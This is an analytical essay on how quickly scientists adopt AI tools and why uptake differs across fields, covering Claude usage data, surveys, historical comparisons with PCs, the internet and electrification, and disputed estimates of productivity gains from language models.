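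Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours, had Claude search obscure databases for evidence that supported his team's findings. It then proposed further analyses, often including the three he already had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some led nowhere, but he said his team could rule them out much faster. He also found that Claude refused to answer some of his questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of its safeguards against biological weapons.

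Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used the workbench mainly for literature reviews. It produced them quickly and recorded the source of each fact, but the reviews contained occasional mistakes, so researchers had to check them carefully. It couldn't read paywalled papers, and Lecoq thought it needed to get better at judging the quality of the papers it did read. All three scientists planned to keep using it. Three interviews can't show how many others use such a workbench, but in these cases the agent took over searching, coding and summarising, and the scientists still decided what to do with the results.

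### Why chatbot use says little about delegation

Use of coding agents in general follows a similar pattern. For its June study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its classifier attributed each important decision to either the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

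People who knew the subject well delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Scientists know their own fields, so they may be able to delegate long stretches of work once they start using agents. But these averages cover every occupation, and Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for scientists. Life, physical and social scientists were among the five largest groups of users whose occupation the classifier could identify.

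Surveys that measure only whether people use AI miss these differences. Suppose that in a department of 100 researchers, 81 each hand over 2% of their work to a chatbot, and 20 of those 81 each hand over another 20% to an agent. The chatbot then does the work of 1.6 researchers (81 × 0.02), and the agent does the work of 4 (20 × 0.2). If the other 19 researchers also started using the chatbot, it would take over only another 0.4 of a researcher's work. If 20 more researchers started using the agent, it would take over the work of another 4. These percentages are invented, but they show why a rise in chatbot use from 81% to 100% could matter much less than a rise in agent use from 20% to 40%.

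Delegated work can also grow while the number of users stays the same, because people give the AI longer tasks or check it less often. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to about 20%. A yearly survey question about whether scientists use AI would not show a change like that.

The way scientists divide up their work may show indirect signs that they are delegating to AI. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers that PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025, each with a statement of what every author did. After ChatGPT's release, the number of people taking part in each task fell below its earlier trend, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each author also did a narrower range of tasks. These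 changes were much larger in teams whose members had never worked together before than in established teams.

This change is consistent with researchers now asking a language model for help they once got from a coauthor. But the statements don't record which teams used one, and pandemic restrictions were ending at the same time, which may also have affected how new teams formed and divided their work.

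## Why do some fields and scientists take up AI faster than others?

Uptake is uneven partly because AI does some kinds of work better than others. A language model can write an analysis script but can't perform surgery on a mouse. Institutions, norms and skills matter too. A scientist may avoid a suitable tool because she doesn't know how to use it or because her employer's lawyers haven't approved it. Better models should close the gaps if AI's abilities account for most of them, but may not if the main causes are institutions, norms and skills.

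### How Anthropic measured use

The most detailed evidence on AI's abilities comes from Anthropic's November 2026 report on scientists' use of Claude. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September, 128,914 in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code.

*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* ("Anthropic's report analysing 200,000 scientific research sessions"; 박, 2026) reports that one automatic classifier identified which sessions were scientific research, and another labelled them by field, subfield and task. To protect privacy, the team kept only labels such as "chemistry" or "data cleaning" and discarded everything else in the conversations.

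The labels come from SciNet, Althoff's catalogue of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields and 318 subfields. Language models wrote the task descriptions in the style of O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation (Althoff, *SciNet*). SciNet also includes estimates of how much time researchers spend on each task, so Anthropic could compare a task's share of Claude sessions with its share of research time. Those shares leave out teaching, peer review and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' time by SciNet's estimate.

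The team tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. It chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the correct label, which made them easier to classify. On the other half, it chose the right task only 64% of the time. Findings about single tasks are therefore less reliable than the broader patterns. When the team dropped the roughly 40% of sessions that the classifier was least sure about, the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

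Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), they were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so their answers don't represent scientists in general.

### Which fields use Claude most?

Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code were about computer science, 7.6 times the field's share of researchers. In Claude's general apps, computer science accounted for 11.9% of sessions, or 2.8 times that share.

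Many of the computer scientists who use Claude Code build AI themselves. Artificial intelligence and machine learning accounts for 1.2% of researchers but 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. This explains only part of computer science's lead, because the rest of the field has 3.1% of researchers and 17.5% of sessions, which is 5.6 times its share of researchers.

Classification errors can't explain the lead either. Suppose that the classifier recognised every computer science session and also labelled 17% of all other sessions as computer science, which would mean that all its mistakes went the same way. If x is the true share of computer science,

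x + 0.17 × (1 − x) = 0.327, so x = 0.19.

Even then, the field would have more than four times its expected share. The classifier may do worse on real conversations than on artificial ones, but it would have to do far worse to produce the whole gap.

Engineering and medicine come next in Claude's general apps, with 8.4% and 7.7% of sessions, but medicine's share is low for the size of the field, as is chemistry's. Mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists account for a larger share of sessions than of scientists. Claude Code use is much more concentrated in quantitative fields, and economics is the only social science that uses it heavily.

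Differences within a field can be as large as those between fields. Researchers in computational biology, computational linguistics and computational neuroscience all use AI especially heavily, although their parent fields have little in common. So do robotics researchers, even though they work with physical machines.

These figures count sessions, so a field can rank high because many of its members use Claude or because a few use it constantly. They also cover only personal plans, so they leave out a chemist who uses Claude through her job at a drug company. A software developer who trains a neural network at home, meanwhile, may be counted as a computer science researcher. Both problems would exaggerate computer science's lead.

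### Which tasks do scientists give to Claude?

| Type of task | Share of research time | Claude's general apps | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both the general apps and Claude Code. Data gathering takes up more research time than anything else, but its share of Claude use was less than half its share of research time. The gap was largest where someone has to collect the data physically, as in a clinic or a biochemistry laboratory. Scientists used Claude more for collecting data online.

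Anthropic then examined whether scientists use Claude most for the work that AI does best. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) ("Work only three days a week! Anthropic's 35-page report") reports that the team rated the tasks by having a language model compare research steps two at a time and judge which one AI could do more easily. The step it chose gained points and the other lost them, much as in the Elo system for ranking chess players.

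Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, had about twice as many sessions in the general apps as their share of research time would predict, and about four times as many in Claude Code. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, such as purifying a mixture, had almost no sessions.

The ratings correlated strongly (0.78) with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives automatic feedback on its results. Developers can train a model on millions of programming or calculation problems because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs or a calculation is right, which it can't easily do for an interpretation of a novel. Tasks that required hands-on work tended to have lower ratings (a correlation of −0.57).

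Hands-on work takes up about 38 to 41% of research time in chemistry, materials science, agriculture and biomedicine, compared with about 4% in most other fields. This should reduce the use of Claude in those four fields, but by a limited amount. If scientists never used Claude for hands-on work and used it equally for every other hour of research, a researcher in a field with 4% hands-on work would have 1.6 times as many sessions (96/60) as a chemist who spends 40% of her research time at the bench. That is far short of the 7.6-fold excess in computer science.

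So most of that excess must come from desk work. AI may be better at programming than at the desk work of other fields, or computer scientists may be more willing to use it.

Scientists can work on ideas and hypotheses without any equipment, and this work ranked first in importance to their results in Anthropic's survey, but Claude got few requests for help with it. EconoTimes reports several possible reasons from the study: some scientists may prefer to come up with their own ideas, others may think AI is bad at it, and the classifier may have assigned sessions that included discussions of ideas to another task.

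In Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, 8% of sessions were for work on ideas and hypotheses, close to the 7.1% of research time that scientists spend on it. This suggests that the limits of the underlying models aren't the only reason scientists use AI less for this work elsewhere. But the workbench has better access to scientific tools and databases, and it attracts scientists who want AI to do more of their research.

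### What do scientists say holds them back?

Usage logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI tools. The best source on their reasons is a survey about AI tools at two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. The organisations invited every employee to take part in June 2024, and 6,215 researchers completed the survey. Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues analysed the answers in *Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (*Research Policy*, 2026). The respondents were broadly representative of the two organisations, which is a clear advantage over surveys by publishers and AI companies.

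When the survey asked respondents why they made limited use of AI, the reasons they most often put in their top two were legal uncertainty, lack of knowledge and concerns about data protection (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025). A more capable model would do little to address these. Respondents wanted clear rules set at a high level, which individual researchers can't provide.

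The survey took place before the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and before most researchers had heard of coding agents. Legal uncertainty may have eased since then, or grown as agents began to handle whole datasets. People's stated reasons also don't show whether they would use AI if the obstacle disappeared, since someone with little interest in AI may find it easier to mention data protection than to say so.

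Men in the German survey used AI more than women. In a 2025 preprint, Chugunova and colleagues wrote that differences in familiarity could "largely" explain this gap. In the later version of the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the gap was "closely associated" with familiarity. Differences in attitude did not explain the gap, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service.

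The cautious wording is better because people become familiar with AI by using it, so comparing equally familiar men and women partly means comparing people who already use it about equally. Other factors, such as less free time to experiment or less encouragement from colleagues, could have kept more women from starting. Training might still help, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap it would close.

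Other researchers give reasons that have more to do with the tools themselves. Ithaka S+R's 2024 survey of biomedical researchers found that doubts about accuracy and uncertainty about how to use AI productively limited adoption. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports that 79% of the scientists Anthropic interviewed named trust and reliability as the top barrier. Marina Chugunova, who led the German survey, also told Fisch that it is difficult for AI to achieve high precision.

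Researchers were more worried about AI errors in Wiley's 2025 survey than in its 2024 survey, even though many more of them were using AI. If distrust came mainly from inexperience with the tools, it should have fallen as use grew. Different people answered each survey, but the result suggests that much of the distrust is a response to real errors.

Organisations can be slow to adopt AI even when their leaders expect it to matter. The product guide cites a Deloitte report in which 78% of leaders in biopharmaceutical and medical technology companies expected AI to play a central part in major change in 2026, but only 14% had fully built it into daily work. These companies can buy the same models as anyone else, so access is not their main problem. However, full implementation is a demanding standard, and some companies may be waiting for tools that can do more of the work.

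### Why do sceptical scientists use AI anyway?

A June 2026 poll by *Nature* suggests that many scientists use AI despite being sceptical of it, so attitudes alone may not explain uptake. Of the 1,907 respondents, 63% said that the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits. Yet 66% used AI tools in their research at least monthly (25% daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly). Because these shares add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must belong to both groups.

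Competition is one reason. Nearly 60% of respondents felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI in their work. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane who studies clinical prediction models, told *Nature* that researchers who want to "stay in the fight" have to use some of the tools. He had used a language model to extract data from articles, a task that would have been very difficult by hand, but the model made mistakes and the quality of the work did not improve.

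*Nature* recruited respondents through its website, social media and newsletter, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. About 34% of respondents never used AI tools, a much higher share than in most other recent surveys. The poll is therefore not a reliable measure of how many scientists are sceptical, but it shows that many sceptics use AI regularly.

Pressure from rivals can also widen the gaps between fields. Suppose AI is slightly more useful in economics than in education research. A few more economists start using it, their colleagues worry about falling behind and copy them, and the gap in use between the two fields soon grows much larger than the difference in usefulness that started it. Social norms would then speed up adoption in some fields, although in the institutional account they mostly slow it.

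Disapproval may do more to hide AI use than to prevent it. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors don't acknowledge the extent of their use. If researchers also understate their use in surveys, fields with stricter norms will appear to lag further behind than they do. Usage logs avoid this problem, so Anthropic's field rankings are worth taking seriously despite their other faults.

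Hostility to AI doesn't seem to be why laboratory scientists are slower to adopt it. In a Microbiology Society survey (2026), 73% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their research and only 8% expected a negative one. Microbiologists may be more optimistic than chemists, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that dislike of AI explains the lag.

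Some scientists also use AI tools for work the tools don't do well. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses AlphaGenome, a specialised model from Google DeepMind that predicts the effects of genetic mutations. Its developers trained it only on human and mouse data, and it performs less well on other species. Kaplow told *Nature* she knows colleagues who use it on other species anyway.

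### Comparing scientists who do similar work

The two explanations are easier to separate where scientists do similar work but use AI at different rates. In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, economists were six to ten times as likely to use coding agents regularly as researchers in education, communication and public health. Many people in all these fields clean datasets and run regressions, so AI should be able to help them in similar ways. Their work probably doesn't differ enough to produce such a wide gap. Programming skills and the habits of colleagues are more likely causes.

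The same survey has an even better comparison, between men and women in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Men used agents far more, but general AI use was fairly even across groups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often as women*. If AI were simply less useful for women's research, women should use chatbots less too. The gap is mainly in agents, which take more skill to set up and more willingness to hand over work.

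Comparisons between tasks, however, show differences that an institution's rules on AI can't explain. Scientists who use Claude heavily for statistics hardly use it for physical work, such as collecting soil samples, although they have the same employer and the same subscription for both.

In many other cases, both explanations fit.

| Difference in use | What AI can do | Institutions, norms and skills |
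|---|---|---|
| Medicine uses Claude little for its size | Researchers spend much of their time with patients | Privacy rules limit what they can put into a chatbot |
| The humanities rarely use Claude Code | AI is worse at interpretation than at calculation | Few scholars program |
| Computational biologists use Claude more than laboratory biologists | Their data and results are already on a computer | They often try new software |
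| Younger scientists use AI more | They do more of the coding and analysis themselves | They have fewer settled habits |

Medicine is the hardest field to interpret, because the work that AI can't do and the data that researchers can't share often involve the same patients. Chemistry is easier because chemists do a lot of hands-on work but rarely handle patient records, so their low use of Claude is better evidence of AI's limits. Even in chemistry, though, companies may forbid staff to enter confidential compounds into a chatbot.

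### How far can the feasibility ratings be trusted?

The strongest evidence for a link between capability and use is that tasks rated highly for AI capability get two to four times their expected share of sessions. But the ratings came from a language model that was trained on a great deal of text about how people use AI. If scientists often write about making charts with Claude, a model may learn to rate charts as easy for AI. Its rating would then partly measure how common that use already is, which would make the link between ratings and use circular.

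This matters little for the lowest-rated tasks, such as purifying a mixture, which Claude clearly can't do. It matters more for desk work. A model might rate statistical tests above historical interpretation because AI does them better or because many more people have written about using AI for statistics, and the ratings would be the same either way.

The estimates of research time have a similar weakness, because they also come from SciNet. If plotting took up 4% of research time and SciNet put it at 2%, plotting's use relative to the time it takes would look twice as high as it really is. The 0.78 correlation with suitability for reinforcement learning is also not fully independent evidence if language models judged both, because their judgments could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

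Language models judged research ideas poorly in at least one large test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, the sociologist James Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Anthropic's ratings of whether AI can do a task may be more accurate than this suggests, because judging whether an idea is good is a different and probably harder problem.

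The study also found that language models did worst in pluralistic fields, where researchers work with competing theories and need to interpret evidence in context. Because scientists made the judgements, this independently supports the view that AI's abilities differ between fields. In Anthropic's survey, 38% of respondents thought AI already matched leading researchers at data analysis, which fits the heavy use of Claude for that work. But most respondents were active AI users, and people may rate AI highly at a task because they use it for that task.

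Even accurate ratings would only show which tasks are easier for AI than others, not whether AI does any of them well. If every task became twice as easy for AI, the ranking would stay the same, so the ratings can't show whether scientists start using AI for a task soon after models become good at it or only years later. To measure that delay, researchers would need to test models on the same tasks over several years and track scientists' use of AI for those tasks over the same period.

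In the meantime, researchers could use SciNet's ratings of the regulatory constraints on each task to compare tasks that are equally feasible for AI but subject to different rules. If scientists used AI much less for the more heavily regulated tasks, that would be good evidence of an institutional barrier, although people who know the rules would need to check these ratings too.

Anthropic is running a randomised experiment with Claude Code among social scientists, which could provide more convincing evidence. If public health researchers with free access used it about as much as economists with free access, cost or lack of opportunity was probably holding them back. A persistent gap would point to skills, local habits or differences in the work itself, and training a random subset of the researchers could help to separate these explanations.

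## Is this uptake slow or fast compared with earlier technologies?

AI use has spread among scientists faster than personal computers or the internet spread among Americans at a similar stage. AI still assists only a small share of working time, although in American science jobs that share appears to have roughly tripled since early 2025.

### The adoption curve and its starting date

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve because people learn about a new technology from existing users. At first there are few users to learn from, and later there are few people left to persuade. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the share of people who use the technology, p, grows at a yearly rate of

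k × p × (1 − p),

where k is a constant for how readily people take it up. Growth is fastest when half of them have done so, even though the odds of use grow by the same factor every year. If the odds double each year, a share of 10% becomes 18%, then 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. The share gains 8 points in the first year and 17 in the fourth, although k hasn't changed.

Most comparisons between technologies count the years since launch, so they depend on which date you choose as the launch. Google researchers published the transformer, the method behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early commercial model, in 2020, and ChatGPT, the first mass-market product, in November 2022. Elsevier found in 2025 that 58% of researchers had used AI for work, which was eight years after the transformer, five after GPT-3 and less than three after ChatGPT.

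The adoption speed of PCs also depends on the start date. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), who chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, counted from the release of the IBM PC in 1981. By 1984, three years later, 25% of American workers used a computer at work. Counting from 1977, when three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale, would make it seven years.

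In *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), the research group Epoch AI defends measuring adoption from ChatGPT's release, arguing that starting from GPT-3 would add only two years and that earlier language models were much less useful. This is reasonable for judging how quickly people adopt a useful tool. A forecast of when a new AI method will change science needs to start earlier, because turning a method into a product also takes time.

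The yearly growth in odds between two dates after launch doesn't depend on the launch date. In the table, the PC and internet figures come from Bick and colleagues, and the recent American figures come from the same team's quarterly survey, as reported in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

| Technology and users | Period | Share of users | Yearly growth in odds |
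|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, American adults | 1984–2003 | 20% to 70% | 1.1 times |
| Internet, American population | 1997–2002 | 20% to 60% | 1.4 times |
| Generative AI, American adults | August 2024–May 2026 | 45% to 62% | 1.5 times |
| Generative AI at work, American workers | August 2024–May 2026 | 33% to 45% | 1.3 times |
| Chatbots, researchers (OUP) | May 2024–September 2026 | 43% to 68% | 1.6 times |
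| AI for work, researchers (Elsevier) | 2024–2025 | 37% to 58% | 2.4 times |

By this measure, generative AI is spreading about as fast among American adults as the internet did, and faster still among researchers. The figures for researchers are less certain because the publishers surveyed different people each time. Extending any of these rates far into the future would also be unwise, because growth in internet use slowed. Use took about two more decades to rise from 60% to 90%, and the yearly growth in its odds fell from a factor of 1.4 to 1.1.

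### University computer networks

An earlier generation of scientists had to wait for their universities to connect to computer networks. BITNET, an early email network, began with the City University of New York and Yale in May 1981. The domain name system, which gives computers on the internet addresses ending in .edu or .com, followed in 1984. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) recorded when 430 American institutions that employed life scientists adopted BITNET and the domain name system.

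Nearly all of the top 25 research institutions had BITNET within five years, and nearly all adopted domain names within a two-year span. Outside the top 50, only half had BITNET by 1990, nine years after it began, and about 60% had a domain name by 1993.

These figures measure access, so they include universities where few biologists sent a message. But the leading universities connected first and probably employed more scientists each, so a larger share of scientists than of institutions had access. Neither problem is likely to reverse the comparison. More than half of researchers had used AI for work within three years of ChatGPT's release, while many American universities took three times as long just to connect.

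Much of the difference comes from cost and convenience. A biologist couldn't use BITNET until her university joined it, but she could open ChatGPT in a browser on the day it came out. Fast uptake is therefore weak evidence that scientists find language models more valuable than earlier scientists found e-mail.

Some universities that connected late had more to gain than earlier adopters. Ding and colleagues found that access to the networks increased the output of scientists at middle-ranking and some lower-ranking institutions. The published version of the study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, also found that BITNET raised scientists' productivity and widened their networks of collaborators. Slow institutions can therefore delay a technology for people who would benefit from it. This could happen again with agents if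 scientists need their university to pay for the agents or approve the agents' access to data.

The date a technology first appears in papers can be a misleading guide to when scientists adopted it. Ding and colleagues cite a study of economics working papers in which no paper gave an e-mail address before January 1997, and almost all did from January 1999. Many universities had already been on BITNET, an early network that carried e-mail, for over a decade, so the two-year rise probably reflects researchers starting to print their addresses rather than starting to use e-mail. Declarations of AI use could similarly jump if journals changed their forms, even if scientists used AI no more than before.

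### Scientists, other workers and the public

The general public has also taken up AI unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates that the time household technologies such as electricity and the microwave needed to reach 70% of American households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. On that trend, ChatGPT would have needed about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and 10.5 to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% were using it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The trend is hard to beat in one respect, because it includes only technologies that reached 70% of households. But ChatGPT also had an advantage, because it has a free version, while people had to buy a microwave.

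Older people have also taken up AI quickly. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), about 34% of Americans aged 65 or over had used an AI service in the past week, three years after ChatGPT's release. A similar share of that age group was online in 2007, 12 years after the internet opened to commercial traffic. However, overall growth in AI use in the United States may be slowing. The share of voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% between the summer and November of 2025.

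Scientists are ahead of most other workers in adopting AI. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 78% of those in computer and mathematical occupations. Among detailed occupations, computer and information research scientists had the highest rate, at 87%. Three of the four tasks for which workers most often use AI are common in research: reading technical documents (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data for trends (57.5%).

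The size of scientists' lead over other workers is uncertain because surveys give different estimates of AI use among workers generally, as well as among scientists. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one in four workers in an October 2025 Federal Reserve survey used generative AI on the job. A month later, Bick and colleagues found that about 41% did. They recruit from a paid online panel, which may attract people who are comfortable with technology. However, their 2024 figure for ChatGPT use was close to the figure from a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses.

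Employers are adopting AI more slowly than their staff. Allen estimates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that about 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025, less than half the share of workers who used it in Bick and colleagues' survey. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Many of the others must have been using free or personal accounts.

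The wide use of language models among scientists is therefore a poor example of slow diffusion. Specialised models are a better example, since even AlphaFold appears as a method in only about 1% of biology papers.

### How much working time does AI assist?

Much of the argument about speed concerns a single survey. In September 2024, the first version of a study by Bick and colleagues found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan called the study a "hype case study", as Goldman reported in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* (2024), because the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. Only one worker in nine used AI every workday, which he considered "glacial" adoption compared with what AI's promoters had predicted.

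In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the comparison with PCs ignored the price of a PC and the hours people spent on one. They thought AI adoption might really have been much slower. The point about price is strong, and Bick and colleagues agree that low cost probably helped AI spread. The point about hours is harder to settle because the government survey behind the 1984 figure asked workers only whether they used a computer for their job, so it would have counted occasional users too.

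The estimate of 0.5 to 3.5% is out of date. Bick and colleagues raised their estimate for late 2024 to between 1 and 5% of work hours, and the 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1 to 7%. The range is wide because respondents report their time using AI in broad categories. Someone who works eight hours a day and uses AI every workday for "15 minutes to 1 hour" could be using it for 3 to 12.5% of their work time.

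The team's quarterly figures use the midpoint of the range. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, AI assisted 6.3% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%. Comparing the 6.3% with the original range's midpoint of 2% would suggest that use had tripled, but much of that apparent growth comes from the revised estimate.

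Most of the real growth came from new users. In late 2024, 27% of workers used AI in a given week, and it assisted about 15% of those users' work hours (4.1 / 27). By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% used it weekly, and it assisted about 16% of their hours (6.3 / 39.2). This small rise gives little support to the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work had stayed flat.

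Average use can stay flat even as experienced users use AI more, if newcomers start with light use. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which would make use deepen over time. They call current adoption "widespread but shallow". More than half of the workers who do a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of the tasks they studied.

The share of work hours assisted by AI has recently risen faster in science jobs than in computer and mathematical jobs. In quarterly figures from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share in life, physical and social science occupations averaged 2.9% in the four quarters to September 2025 and 9.6% in the next three. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average rose from 10.3% to 12.2% over the same periods.

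The quarterly figures for science are very noisy, ranging from 1.3% to 12.7%. Only about 1% of American workers have science jobs, so each figure probably depends on a few dozen people. Averaging several quarters helps, and the rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The category also leaves out most professors, whom the official classification counts as teachers. The latest figure, 10.1%, is lower than the rough estimate of 17% from OpenAI's and Google's surveys, as one would expect if those surveys attracted people keener on AI.

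All these estimates count only the time people spend actively using AI, so they miss most of the work agents do on their own.

### What factory electrification suggests about the lag

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example of slow effects from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper compared computers with electric power. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet by about 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

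As History News Network explains in its account of David's paper, a single huge steam engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the factory floors around the engine. Owners who replaced it with one large electric motor kept the same building and belts, and gained little. With a separate motor for each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, and learning how took experiments in many industries.

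David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War, which they attributed to the new kind of factory. That was nearly 40 years after the first generating stations, a gap made up of two delays. Hardly any factories ran on electricity for about the first 20 years, so there was little to reorganise. The surge came roughly 20 years after that.

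Scientists have largely skipped the first delay with chatbots. The second delay could also be shorter for groups that work only with data, because they can change their routines without putting up a new building. A chemistry department that wants robots to run its experiments may well need a new building.

The speed of adoption is therefore harder to judge by depth of use than by breadth. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, AI assists perhaps a tenth of the hours in American science jobs. The 1984 survey didn't record hours of PC use, so it can't be used to check whether PCs had got further by the same age. Electric power had barely entered factories at that age, so AI's small share of hours now is weak evidence that its eventual effect will be small.

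## Has AI use led to more papers, better papers or more discoveries?

Scientists produce more papers once they start using language models, but the increase is probably well below the 36 to 60% that the first large study reported. The evidence that AI makes papers better is weaker. Faster discovery is the hardest effect to detect, because most studies compare averages over thousands of papers, and a major discovery may appear in only one of them.

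### Output after a scientist's first use of a language model

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). They checked each abstract for word patterns typical of text written by a language model, and treated the date of an author's first flagged abstract as the date that author began using such a model. They then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

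The comparison group accounts for growth that would have happened anyway. For example, if a group of users goes from 100 preprints a month to 150 while the comparison group goes from 100 to 110, the estimated gain is 150 / 110 − 1, or 36%, instead of 50%.

The estimated gains in output were 36.2% for arXiv, 52.9% for bioRxiv and 59.8% for SSRN. These estimates exclude the main AI subfields, where output was growing quickly for other reasons. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. Names are a rough guide to someone's first language, but one would expect this pattern if the models mainly save people the effort of writing in English.

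### Why the method can find a gain where there is none

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to the way the study dates adoption. An author who posts more papers in a month gives the detector more chances to flag one. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

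1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 15%, the chance of at least one flag in a month is 15% with one paper and 39% with three. The month of the first flag therefore tends to be one with more papers than usual.

The month before adoption has the opposite bias. It can't contain a flagged paper, or it would have been the adoption month itself, so it tends to have fewer papers. The study used this month as its baseline. Later months have no such restriction, so output seems to rise even if the author's habits never change. If papers arrive at random at an average rate of μ a month (a Poisson distribution) and each has a probability p of being flagged, the baseline month averages μ × (1 − p) papers. Later months average μ, which is higher by a factor of 1 / (1 − p). With p at 15%, the apparent gain is 18%.

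Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed. When they dated adoption from the first flag, they found a statistically significant gain 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when they chose dates at random. They then repeated the study on real arXiv data, replacing the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. The table shows their average results, converted to percentages.

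| What triggered the flag | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector, after ChatGPT's release | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random choice | 35% |
| AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

The same method also shows a 45% productivity gain from writing the word "data" in an abstract. That gain can't be a real effect of the word, so the original estimates can't show how much language models raise output. Renault and colleagues claim only that this method would find a gain even if the true effect of language models were zero.

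### What survives of the estimate

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the bias is real but too small to explain their result. The size of the bias depends on how often a rule flags papers, and the rules in the comment flagged papers at different rates from the detector. When they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate of 14.7%, the gain was still smaller than with the detector. They also tried designs in which the quiet month before the first flag can't inflate the result.

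| Comparison | Extra output |
|---|---|
| AI detector against a random flag at the same rate | 13% (20% with a stricter detector) |
| Authors flagged in 2023, early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% (25% with a stricter detector) |
| Newly flagged authors against similar authors not flagged so far | 7% |

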